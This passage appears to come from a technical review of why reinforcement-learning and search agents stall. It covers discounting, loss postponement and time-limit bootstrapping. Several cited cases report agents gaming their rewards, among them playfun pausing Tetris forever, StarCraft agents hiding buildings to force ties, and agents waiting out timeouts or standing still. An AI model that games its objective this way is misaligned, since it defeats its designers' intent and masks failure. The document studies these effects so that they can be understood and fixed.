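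With exponential discounting, Lamont and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1 and found no step at which the agent departed from its previous plan. At 0.4 and below, it always took the small reward of 4, for a total of 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always worked for the large reward of 1,000 and earned 33,000. With hyperbolic discounting at one setting, k = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once and then work for the 1,000. It therefore kept taking the 4 for all 200 steps and earned 792, which they call "eternally procrastinating".

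The experiment shows the predicted pattern, but the value of k that produced it is puzzling. By the paper's formula, at k = 1.8 starting at once is worth about 100 and taking a 4 first is worth about 89, so the agent should have started at once. The agent also became far-sighted when k was above 1.8, even though a larger k means steeper discounting. The result is therefore better evidence that procrastination can occur than evidence of the conditions under which it occurs.

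Lamont and colleagues also tried power discounting, in which a reward's weight depends on how long after the start of the run it arrives, not on how far it is from the present. This function is time-consistent and makes the agent more patient as the run goes on. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to alternate between the two, and finally worked for the large reward every time. A stall can therefore end without a timeout or any useful computation if the agent's discounting changes over time, which a fixed γ doesn't allow.

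Hyperbolic discounting can also come from a risk that the episode will end. Fedus and colleagues explain that if the risk per step is constant but unknown, averaging over its possible values can give the hyperbolic curve. An agent that treated its own survival as evidence that the risk is low would grow more patient and remain consistent, but the procrastinating agent returns to its original uncertainty each time it plans.

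### When waiting is optimal

With a fixed γ, a positive V and a world that stays the same, waiting always lowers the return. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a rule for cases where the reward grows during the wait. The agent should wait as long as the reward's proportional growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. In reinforcement learning the discount rate is −ln γ, or about 1% per step at γ = 0.99, so waiting is worthwhile for a reward that grows by 2% per step but not for one that grows by 0.5%.

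If the reward's proportional growth rate is constant, the agent should either act at once or wait forever. A finite wait is optimal only if growth slows relative to discounting. For example, a reward that starts at zero and increases by the same amount at every step has a proportional growth rate of 1/τ after τ steps. The best time to collect it is after 1/(−ln γ) steps, or about 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

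Tannira and Bettencourt apply the same rule to gathering information. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and an untested one has a 10% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise gives nothing. Trying the untested option once lowers the expected reward at that step from 0.9 to 0.1, a loss of 0.8. In return, the agent has a 10% chance of earning an extra 0.1 at every later step. The trial is worthwhile at γ = 0.99, where the discounted value of this gain is 0.99, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is only 0.09.

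Their paper is mathematical and trains no agents, but it limits what experimenters can infer from how long an agent waits. A reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on behaviour as heavier discounting, so experimenters must know what the agent stood to gain by waiting before they can tell how steeply it discounts. That gain may come from a changing world or, on the computation explanation, from the agent's own better choices.

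### The opportunity cost of time

Time can have a cost without any discounting if the agent could be earning rewards elsewhere. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, used this idea to explain how fast animals respond. Their simulated rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever for food, and also how long to take over it. It aims for the highest average reward per unit of time, after subtracting the cost of effort. An action that takes time τ has an effort cost of C/τ, so hurrying is expensive. It also costs the rat R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, because the rat gives up that much by being busy. In the simplest case, the sum of the two costs is lowest at

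τ = √(C/R̄)

If the average reward becomes four times as large, the best response time halves. This applies to every action, including those that earn no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its average reward is higher and it should also groom faster to get back to the lever.

Niv and colleagues also proposed that the brain signals the average reward through its background level of dopamine. The evidence is mixed. A review, *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?*, describes an experiment in which people responded faster when average rewards were higher, and this effect was stronger after they took L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But a later experiment, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), reports in its title an effect of dopamine that does not depend on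 the cost of time. The argument about the cost of time does not depend on which signal the brain uses.

For an artificial agent that repeats a task indefinitely, the opportunity cost of a wasted step is the average reward per step. It works like a step penalty whose size depends on how well the agent performs, so an agent that earns little reward also loses little by idling. If the task takes 1,000 steps and gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.001 by wasting a step anywhere in the task. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the loss is very different at the beginning and end of the task. At γ = 0.9999, with later repetitions included in V, it is 0.00095 at 1,000 steps from the next reward and 0.00105 at 10 steps. As γ approaches 1, the discounted loss, (1 − γ)V, approaches the average reward.

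Jarboui and Akakzia cite the related result that the best policy under discounting also earns the highest average reward when γ is above some critical value. This critical value can be arbitrarily close to 1, where training is least stable.

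## Stalling to postpone a loss

A wasted step reduces an agent's return by c + (1 − γ)V. This amount is negative when V is low enough, so an agent in a bad position can raise its return by delaying.

### When an endless stall beats losing

Suppose that the agent's next real move loses the game, for a terminal reward of −L, and that it can instead pause for a step at a penalty of c. Losing now returns −L, and pausing for ever returns −c/(1 − γ). The endless pause is better when c/(1 − γ) is smaller than L, that is, when

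c < (1 − γ)L

For L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01. The agent should never make the losing move if its per-step penalty is below this, and should make it at once if the penalty is higher.

A temporary pause also improves the agent's return. Without a step penalty, delaying a loss of L by k steps reduces it to γᵏL, measured from the start of the pause. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 1 shrinks to about 0.37 after 100 stalled steps and to 0.007 after 500. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, pausing for 100 steps and then losing gives a return of −0.68, while pausing forever gives −0.5.

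| Discount factor γ | Step penalty below which an endless stall beats a loss of 1 | Size of the loss after 100 stalled steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without discounting or a step penalty, an agent that loses after a million steps still gets a return of −1, so delaying the loss gains nothing. An agent that pauses forever gets 0, because it never loses. Any step penalty eventually makes pausing worse than losing, unless a step limit ends the episode first.

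This jump from −1 to 0 makes the permanent pause hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose the agent pauses with probability q at each step and otherwise makes the losing move. Its expected return is −(1 − q)L/(1 − γq), which gives the following results for L = 1.

| Probability of pausing at each step | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.92 | −1 |
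| 0.99 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.09 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in q raises the return when rewards are discounted, so an algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps can reach an endless pause. Without discounting, the return does not improve until q is exactly 1.

Without discounting, a loss counts the same whenever it comes, so training does not reward an agent for postponing it. An experiment on game-playing agents fits this account. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) compared agents trained with different reward functions by matching them against a perfect player. At the end of training, agents with a "primitive" reward still did not hold out as long as they could in lost positions. Agents with a hand-tuned reward, which suited the way the researchers scored the matches, soon played optimally.

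Stalling can also be the best policy when a loss is only possible. Suppose the next move wins 1 with probability p and otherwise loses L. Without a step penalty, stalling forever is better than making the move whenever p is below L/(1 + L). With L = 1, an agent with a 45% chance of winning should stall. With L = 2, it should stall unless its chance is above two thirds. A step penalty of 0.005 at γ = 0.99 lowers the threshold for L = 1 from 50% to 25%. Designers who make the penalty for losing larger than the reward for winning therefore widen the range of positions in which their agents do best to stall.

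### The program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) describes playfun, a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games and pauses Tetris before it can lose. Playfun ignores the picture and sound and reads only the console's 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory.

The program gets its objectives from a short recording of Murphy playing the game, without being told what winning means. A companion program, learnfun, looks for lists of memory locations whose values tended to rise during the recording. It compares the values in each list in order, so a later location matters only when all the earlier ones are tied. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the world number could come first and the level number second, because the level number drops back to 1 when Mario enters a new world. Learnfun generates many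 such lists to serve as objectives and gives more weight to those that rose further between the start and the end of the recording.

Playfun chooses its moves by searching ahead in an emulator, a software copy of the console whose state it can save and restore. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or about 1 to 13 seconds. Each round, the program takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move. It tries each move, plays out all the futures from the resulting position, and checks how far the objectives have risen or fallen by the end. It then commits to the move with the best score, replaces some of the worst futures, and starts again. An hour of searching on a fast desktop computer produced about 16 seconds of play.

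In Tetris, placing a block earns a few points, which may be why the program stacks blocks quickly and carelessly. It can make its final pause because Murphy's recording included the Start button.

Because playfun doesn't discount, the threshold c < (1 − γ)L does not explain this pause. The program compares the memory at the end of each future with the current memory, regardless of when changes occur in between. The pause resembles the undiscounted case, in which stopping forever avoids the loss altogether. A search program can find that option easily because it only has to compare a future that stays paused with one that ends in defeat, without making small changes to the probability of pausing.

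Waiting may also have raised the score directly. While developing playfun, Murphy sometimes found that none of its futures pressed any buttons anymore. He explained that waiting usually improves some objectives, because the game's internal frame counters keep rising, as does the memory location that tracks the position in the music. He responded by limiting how common any button sequence could become and by keeping some futures completely random. Some of the objectives inferred for Tetris also rose smoothly throughout the recording, and he took these to be frame counters. If they kept rising while the game was paused, pausing in effect earned the program a reward for surviving as well as avoiding a loss. Murphy did not rerun Tetris without these objectives, so it is unknown how much each incentive contributed to the pausing.

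Playfun infers its objectives from a recording and adjusts how often it tries certain button sequences as it plays, but it finds the Tetris pause by searching at that moment. The pause is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning produces such behaviour, though it shows that pausing can be the best choice under a badly chosen objective. Popular accounts often present playfun as a program that learned to pause. A post on the technology site Hackaday, for example, describes software that "plays the game over and over, learning" which inputs succeed.

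Playfun's behavior also depends on how much a loss lowers its score. At the start of one level, Mario jumped into an easily avoided pit. Murphy explained that the objectives did not include lives and that going back a single screen lowered the score only slightly. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted its lives at first, but it became careful and began to pause once it had only one left.

### Pausing in Bubble Bobble

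One of these pauses lasted about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time. The program then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy interpreted the pause as a way of using up bad futures until a good one came along at random. Each round of search took ten frames, so the pause allowed about a hundred rounds. Under his settings, each round replaced five futures with new ones and seven with altered copies of the best, for a total of about 1,200 replacements.

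Murphy suggested that paused states probably look like modest progress to Playfun, because the music position is still advancing. Such rising counters may explain why the program selected the pause. It then searched while paused and played better afterwards, which looks like good evidence for a computation explanation, but the search explains only how the pause helped. Playfun scores a future by the memory it leads to and adds nothing for the extra search that a pause allows, so it could not have chosen the pause for that benefit.

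Training could change that, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm would make idle steps more frequent if they regularly led to more reward. Playfun's pause shows only that a stall can be useful for computation without having arisen for that purpose.

Murphy proposed letting the program skip a turn so that it could replace bad futures without pressing pause, but he does not report trying this. If the change stopped the program from pausing in Bubble Bobble but not in Tetris, the search explanation would fit Bubble Bobble better than Tetris.

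### Pushing a loss past the search depth

Game-playing programs that search can also delay a loss by mistake. The computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner described this in the 1970s and called it the horizon effect. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead does not examine anything beyond that depth. If it is about to lose a piece, it may make a forcing move that pushes the loss just past the search depth, and then evaluate the position as if the piece were safe.

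Suppose a chess program searches six half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) and finds that it will lose a bishop, worth three pawns, on the sixth. It can give up a pawn with check, which the opponent has to answer. This takes two half-moves and delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth, beyond the reach of the search. The search now counts a loss of one pawn instead of three, so the program gives up the pawn. It later loses the bishop as well, for a total loss of four pawns' worth of material.

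The same preference for delay can therefore come from a correct calculation or a faulty one. An agent that discounts a loss can predict exactly when the loss will come and still gain by postponing it, and searching further ahead would not change its choice. The chess program wrongly treats the loss as avoided. It does not discount, and its delay makes the final result worse. A search of eight half-moves would stop it from giving up the pawn in this position.

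The Tetris pause is not an error of this type, because even an unlimited search would find that a permanently paused game never ends in defeat. Playfun looks at most 800 frames ahead, which mainly affects when it detects the danger. Murphy saw a little sensible play as the screen filled up, which he attributed to the end of the game becoming visible in some futures. He also warned that the longest future must extend past Mario's return to the game after a death, because the memory barely changes until then and a shorter search would miss the loss.

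### Trained agents that stay put

In the Atari game Pitfall!, the player runs through a jungle full of hazards in search of treasure. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that random exploration in Pitfall! and Tennis, another Atari game, is more likely to produce negative rewards than positive ones. As a result, many simpler agents learn that staying put is best in the short term. This fits the cost formula, because the value V of moving is then negative.

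However, V here is the value of moving under the agent's own clumsy policy, and a better player would not expect a loss. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that penalties in Pitfall! can be as small as 1 point, while positive rewards are between 2,000 and 5,000. This combination required a change to the paper's training method, in which an agent practises from points along a recorded demonstration and an attempt ends if its score falls behind the demonstration's. The researchers allowed the score to fall 250 points behind, because otherwise losing a single point could end the attempt.

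A common adjustment to the rewards may make stalling more likely. Machado and colleagues note that some agents replace every reward with −1, 0 or 1, according to its sign, so that the same settings work across games. A route with five losses of 1 point and one treasure of 2,000 points earns 1,995 points in the game but −4 after this change. An agent trained on the changed rewards would do better to stand still than to take that route, however well it had learned the game.

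Machado and colleagues propose the negative-reward explanation but do not test it by changing the reward. They add that some recent agents could sometimes overcome the problem, so the game's rewards alone do not make staying put inevitable. They also report only that agents stay put in Tennis, whereas the familiar story is that Atari agents refuse to serve.

A comparison between two other games gives some indirect support. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, where the score never goes down, and on Private Eye, where it does. The Montezuma's Revenge agent did not learn to avoid monsters that cost it a life, while the Private Eye agent avoided objects that cost it points. Agents therefore seem to avoid what the reward penalises. But the games differ in many other ways, and avoiding a hazard differs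 from refusing to move.

In *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa* (2007), a learning agent playing a card game could sit out a hand and keep its chips, but it could lose three chips in one hand by playing badly. It lost early, stopped playing, tried a few more hands after about forty hands, lost again and then stopped for good. The researchers called this "cowardice". They considered making the agent act at random more often, but that left it playing too much like a random player. Forcing it to play its first 200 hands solved the problem.

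Under the same rewards and rules, an agent with more practice went on playing. The early agent correctly learned from negative rewards that its own play lost chips, so it began sitting out. Sitting out then kept it from exploring and improving, so the stalling continued.

One way to check whether the reward explains a stall is to compute the best policy for that reward and compare it with what the agent learned. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes teaching exercises in a small grid world, makes this comparison for an agent that ends its episodes too early. With a reward of 5 for falling into a pit, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. An exact calculation showed that, from the start, going to the goal was worth 6.38 and going to the pit only about 4.0. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. Likewise, if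 an agent stands still in a game where the calculation shows that moving is better, the reward does not fully explain the stall. Atari games are too large for such a calculation, but if a player can reliably score above zero, standing still is not optimal for the game's own score.

### Agents that avoid a fight

*StarCraft II* (2017) reports a case of stalling that computation during the stall is unlikely to explain. Its agents played the strategy game StarCraft II against the easiest built-in opponent, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. None learned to win a game. The most successful agent used its faction's ability to lift buildings off the ground and move them out of range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before the game was declared a tie at 30 minutes.

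A tie was worth more than a loss, so the reward explains the behaviour well. The network had no memory, so extra steps could not help it process the same position further. A version with memory did less well. The researchers did not change the value of a tie to see whether the agent would stop hiding its buildings. They trained other agents on the game's built-in score, and most of those kept their initial workers mining and built nothing more. The behaviour changed with the reward, but the two rewards differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward for avoiding a loss.

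Loss postponement is a limited explanation when both players are learning agents, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, only one side can correctly expect to lose. The other gains by forcing a result. If both stall, then either both expect a draw, at least one is misjudging its position, or their rewards include something besides the result. *GameSmith* (2026) trained language models by having them play computer-generated games against themselves, and its results are a counterexample to the idea that such training drifts towards safe draws. A draw returned 0 to both sides, yet the draw rate on these games stayed between 3% and 15% throughout training for every model.

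Two agents can more easily learn to leave each other alone when fighting lowers the reward for both. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), kills almost vanished by the end of training in one version of a survival game. The agents attacked often when nobody was in range but almost stopped when an opponent came near, so they had not simply failed to learn what attacking did. In another version, an early kill led to poor rewards, while the agents earned high rewards in episodes where they never met. The reward explanation is plausible, but the versions also differed in the objects available, so comparing them does not test it.

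Designers can create the same problem with small rewards meant to guide an agent. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) gave computer-controlled fighters a reward for staying near an evasive opponent, along with a term for retreating. In some episodes both sides retreated and nobody fought. The researchers blamed the retreat term, which could cancel out the reward for staying close, and halved the coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.015. Halving all three leaves their ratios unchanged, so the retreat term could still cancel out the reward for staying close. The change does make them smaller relative to the rewards for damage, death, victory and defeat. It was therefore a practical repair that did not cleanly test the researchers' explanation.

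The most direct evidence comes from a shooting game in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025). With a penalty of 400 for getting shot, the agent learned to hide from bullets behind mountains instead of trying to win. When the researchers halved the penalty to 200, it learned a more balanced policy. They also lowered the penalty for firing without ammunition to 10, because higher values had led the agent to avoid shooting altogether. Both changes reduced a penalty, and both had the effect the loss explanation predicts. However, the researchers describe them as adjustments made during development and do not report how often the agent hid before and after.

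An agent can learn to avoid a specific place where it once lost reward. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes a hobby project in which Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. Part of the agent's reward depended on the total level of the creatures in its party. The total fell sharply when it once deposited several of them at a Pokémon Center. It then avoided Pokémon Centers, where it could have healed its party, until Whidden changed the reward. Before he introduced the reward for levels, the agent had also fled from every battle, but it did so because fighting earned it nothing, not to avoid a loss.

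Cautious play can also win. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), an agent in a simulated tennis match (not the Atari game) relied on blocks and defensive lobs. It won 98% of its matches, so most of its long rallies were progress towards a win. The researchers suggest that it played this way because the penalty for losing a point was larger than the reward for winning one, and because long rallies carried no penalty. They also mention that its opponents did not adapt to repeated patterns and that the agent tended to favour actions with predictable rewards. They did not vary the rewards to find out which of these mattered.

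An agent may also hold back until a danger has passed. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) trained two agents whose paths crossed, with a large negative reward for a collision. One learned to go straight ahead, and the other learned to wait for it to pass. The waiting agent avoided the loss and then went on to its target, so its wait belongs with the cases in which the world changes.

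Stalling can even turn a winning position into a draw. The agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker one, and some games it could have won against people ended in draws. Stratego declares a draw after a long period without an attack, and the agent's input included how close the game was to that point. To discourage the repetition without retraining the agent or changing its reward, the researchers limited its repeated threats and altered this input during play so that the draw appeared closer than it was. The second technique makes sense only if the agent was delaying a win, because an agent stalling to escape a loss would have had no reason to hurry as a draw approached.

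## Time limits and waiting for the episode to end

Most training environments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so an agent can avoid a loss by stalling until the timeout. Whether stalling raises its return depends on how the learning algorithm accounts for the time after the timeout.

### Two ways to count a timeout

Many algorithms update their value estimates after every step. The algorithm takes the reward r, adds the discounted estimate for the next state s′, and moves its estimate for the current state towards the total. This total is the learning target:

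y = r + γV(s′)

When the task itself ends the episode, no rewards follow, so the target is just r. At a timeout, the algorithm can treat the timeout as a true end, with a future value of zero, and use y = r (the cut-off target). Alternatively, it can keep the term γV(s′), as if the episode had continued (the continuing target). Software and papers often call a true end a "termination" and a timeout a "truncation". *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a code library for reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction, with a value of zero after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation.

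Pardo and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on what the limit is for. If the agent's task is to do as well as it can in a fixed time, the future after the timeout is worth nothing, and the agent needs to see how much time remains. If the designer uses the limit only to restart the agent often and vary its experience, the cut-off target is a mistake. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the continuing target as standard practice at time limits, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

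Suppose an agent wastes the last step before the timeout in a state with a value of −10, with a step penalty of 0.02 and γ = 0.99. The continuing target for that step is −0.02 − 9.9 = −9.92, while the cut-off target is −0.02 because it leaves out all value after the timeout. In a state with a value of 10, the continuing target is 9.88 and the cut-off target is still −0.02. The cut-off target therefore makes running out of time look attractive in bad positions and unattractive in good ones.

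Other endings have the same effect. *ReBound* (2026), on driving agents, points out that marking a collision as a true end makes the learned value include only the return up to the first collision. Kostrikov and colleagues note that an imitation agent commonly learns to finish the episode early when its rewards are mostly negative, as they tend to be at the start of training, because zero reward is better than more penalties.

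### Waiting out the remaining steps

If an agent wastes all n remaining steps and the timeout counts as a true end, its return is

−c − γc − … − γⁿ⁻¹c = −c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

or −nc without discounting. Waiting is better than an immediate loss of size L when c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) is less than L. The following returns are for a step penalty of 0.02.

| Steps left | Return from waiting, γ = 0.99 | Return from waiting, γ = 1 |
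|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| 50 | −0.79 | −1.00 |
| 68 | −0.99 | −1.36 |
| 100 | −1.27 | −2.00 |
| No limit | −2.00 | −∞ |

An agent facing a loss of 1 should lose at once if the episode has no time limit, because stalling forever returns −2. If there is a limit, the agent does better to wait for the episode to end whenever 68 or fewer steps remain. Without discounting, waiting is still better if fewer than 50 steps remain, although a positive step penalty normally rules out stalling to escape a loss in that case.

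Waiting beats losing immediately only if it lasts until the timeout. An agent that pauses for 20 steps and then loses gets a return of −1.18 at γ = 0.99, compared with −1 for losing immediately. When stalling comes from discounting alone, every extra step of delay helps a little, but here almost the whole gain arrives on the last step. An agent that sees the clock can still learn to wait by working backwards from the end. With one step left, waiting returns −0.02 and losing returns −1, so the choice is easy to learn. Once the agent has learned it, waiting with two steps left returns about −0.04, and so on back to 68 steps left.

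The incentive to wait disappears under the continuing target. With 50 steps left, if the agent would still lose were the episode to go on, waiting is worth −0.79 − 0.61 = −1.39 (summed before rounding), so the agent should lose at once.

The earlier formula for the cost of a wasted step assumed that nothing changes while the agent stalls, but the remaining time does change. If V(n) is the value of going on at once with n steps left, the cost becomes

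c + (1 − γ)V(n − 1) + [V(n) − V(n − 1)]

The term in brackets is the value of one more time step. In a maze with a reward of 1 for leaving, no penalty and no discounting, an agent that is ten steps from the exit with 100 steps left can waste up to 90 steps and still get the full reward, but if it wastes 91 it gets nothing. A time limit therefore gives the agent no reason to hurry until it has only just enough time left to finish, as with Leela and the fifty-move rule.

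### Experiments with the clock shown and hidden

Pardo and colleagues describe a minimal case, the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives −1 at every later step. The episode ends after T steps, and rewards after that don't count. The best policy is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, so that the episode ends before the first penalty.

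An agent that observes the remaining time can learn this. An agent that can't observe it sees the same state A each time, so if it always makes the same choice there, it must jump at once or never. For T of 3 or more, never jumping is better. If the episode continued after the timeout, jumping would return 1 − 99 = −98 at γ = 0.99, and no agent should jump.

In this problem, the agent stops waiting on its own and takes a well-timed, profitable action. The wait could be mistaken for deliberation, but a problem with two states and two actions requires none. When the best moment to act depends on the time remaining, a stall that ends in good play is therefore weak evidence that the agent was using the delay to compute.

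Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on their Two-Goal Gridworld, where episodes are limited to three steps. One goal gives a reward of 50, and another, in the opposite corner, gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, but staying in place carries none. All three agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values.

| Agent | Sees remaining time | Learning target at a timeout | What it learned |
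|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Cut-off | Go for the closest goal, even when it is out of reach |
| Time-aware | Yes | Cut-off | Go for the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | No | Continuing | Go for the most rewarding goal |

Only the time-aware agent stalls, and it is right to. The standard agent keeps moving because its value estimates combine different time steps. The value of a square next to the 50 corner settles at 49. In squares further away, a third of the agent's moves fall on the last step, where the target is −1, and two thirds use the estimate for the next square. The value of each such square is therefore −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 times the value of its best neighbour. This gives 31.3 two moves from the 50 corner and 12.0 four moves away, although no agent can cover four squares in three steps. The best possible return from there is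 0, which the agent gets by standing still. Pardo and colleagues add that methods which learn from complete returns, without using estimates for the next state, avoid this error but still cannot solve problems like Last Moment.

In the queue-of-cars task, an agent one place from the exit does best to wait only if it has time to spare. On the last step, overtaking is more likely to succeed than waiting. An agent that observed the time left learned to adjust its choices to both the time and its position. Agents that didn't observe it learned fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, and these mixtures differed between training runs.

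The other experiments used simulated bodies and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and stability on many of 19 standard movement tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying alive. The time-aware agent hopped forward, then threw itself forward just before the 300-step limit. It would have fallen if the episode had continued. The agent trained on the same task without the remaining time as an input and without discounting stood still and collected the survival bonus.

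Discounting reduces how much the return from a single pose varies with the time left. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 1, the expected return from standing upright is 300 at the start of an episode and 1 on the last step, though the observation is the same. At γ = 0.99 it falls from 95 to 1, with most of the drop near the end. On a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that the time-aware agent's value estimates declined correctly as time ran out, while the agent that could not observe the time learned a constant value. The Hopper comparison shows that hiding the remaining time from the agent contributed to the stall, but Pardo and colleagues did not test the agent without the survival bonus.

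The continuing target also worked on tasks meant to go on indefinitely. A Hopper agent trained with it on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, agents had to push a cube to a series of goals. After training on 50-step episodes, they reached far more goals in 1,000-step tests with the continuing target than with the cut-off one.

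The continuing target had another benefit in a gridworld with a 200-step limit, where the algorithm stored past steps and learned from them again. With the cut-off target, a larger store made learning much worse. Old records reflect how often an earlier policy ran out of time, and the current policy may run out of time more or less often. With the continuing target, the size of the store made almost no difference.

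### How a hidden clock changes a stall

Timeouts appear random to an agent that cannot observe the time. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent risk depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode appears to have a 1/T chance of ending there at each step, but if it always leaves at once, there appears to be no such risk.

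This can make a stall self-sustaining. Take the earlier position, where the next real move loses 1 and waiting costs 0.02 per step, and suppose the agent is in it from the start of an 80-step episode. An agent that always waits meets the timeout on one visit in 80, so the cut-off target gives waiting a value of

−0.02/(1 − 0.99 × 79/80) = −0.89

That looks better than losing, so the agent keeps waiting, although its actual return from the start is −1.10. An agent that always loses at once never reaches a timeout. It estimates the value of waiting as −0.02 − 0.99 = −1.01, slightly worse than losing, so it keeps losing. Two training runs with the same reward could therefore settle on opposite behaviour. An agent that observes the time remaining would lose at once with 80 steps left, but would wait if it reached the same position with 68 or fewer left.

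Agents often perform adequately without being told how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues list several reasons: the limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance travelled, or heavy discounting may make the missing information harmless. A network with memory may also keep track of time by counting steps from the start, which is enough to determine how many remain if the limit never varies.

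*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) gives evidence that memory can act as a clock. In demonstrations of two repetitive robot tasks, elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time for one task and 80% for the other. Robot policies with memory, trained to imitate such demonstrations, overestimated their progress after an interval in which nothing had happened. These policies learned by imitation, not from reward, but the result matters for experiments on stalling because leaving the time out of a recurrent network's input doesn't guarantee that the network has no clock. A time limit that varies randomly from episode to episode, like the one in the Sokoban training, better hides exactly when an episode will end.

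### Simulated pedestrians that stand still

In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) worked out when a time limit makes standing still the best policy, and then changed the reward. They wanted simulated pedestrians to walk to a goal using as little energy as people do. In their basic model, a person moving at speed v uses e + wv² joules per second for each kilogram of body weight, with typical values of e = 2.23 and w = 1.26. Walking at √(e/w), or about 1.33 metres per second, uses the least energy per metre.

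At that speed, walking uses energy twice as fast as standing still. Walking to the goal therefore uses less energy than standing until the timeout only if the time limit is more than twice the walking time. Their limit was 20 seconds, so by this formula an agent more than about 13 metres from its goal should stand still, even without discounting. At γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, the distance falls to about 8 metres for an agent moving at a constant speed, because discounting gives less weight to the energy it would use by standing later in the episode.

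Kwiatkowski and colleagues rejected one remedy, a longer time limit, as inefficient. They instead penalized agents that had not arrived by the timeout, with a penalty equal to an estimate of the energy the agents would still need. This has much the same effect as the continuing target, because it gives the time after the timeout an estimated value instead of zero.

One experiment tested the parts of the reward in a scenario where 40 agents cross a circle. The agents first learned to walk to their goals under a different reward, then trained further under one of the rewards being tested.

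| Reward in the second phase | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, reward for progress, reward for arrival, timeout penalty | 0.99 | Agents walk to their goals efficiently |
| The same without the reward for progress | 0.99 | Less efficient, and fewer agents arrive |
| Energy and reward for arrival only | 0.99 | Agents stand still for the whole episode |
| Energy only | 0.99 | Agents stand still for the whole episode |
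| Energy only | 1 | As good as the full reward |

In this reward ablation, the second and third rows differ only in the timeout penalty. Agents that already knew how to walk stopped walking without the timeout penalty, so neither poor skill nor a lack of exploration at the start of training can explain why they stopped.

The result without discounting (γ = 1) is harder to interpret, because standing still may have been slightly better there too. Agents crossing the circle used about 50 joules per kilogram on average, while standing still for 20 seconds uses about 45 at the typical values. The agents may have kept walking because they were already walking when the second phase began. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where an agent stops even though the time limit is long enough for walking to be better. It starts with random movements, which use energy without ever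 reaching the goal, so it learns to slow down and then stop.

The form of the estimate also affected the agents' behavior. One version of the timeout penalty assumed that an agent would cover the remaining distance in a straight line at the ideal speed. Agents then approached their goals slowly and let the episode time out, because this assumption kept the penalty for the remaining distance low. The version in the table used each agent's average speed so far, so moving slowly increased the penalty.

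### What should change when the limit changes

If a stall depends on a timeout, its timing should depend on when the episode ends. In the Last Moment problem, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps lengthens the wait from 49 steps to 99. In the losing position with a penalty of 0.02, an agent that observes the time remaining should wait only in the last 68 steps, whether the limit is 100 or 1,000. A stall that stays in the first few steps under both limits has some other cause, unless the agent has too little time to detect the difference.

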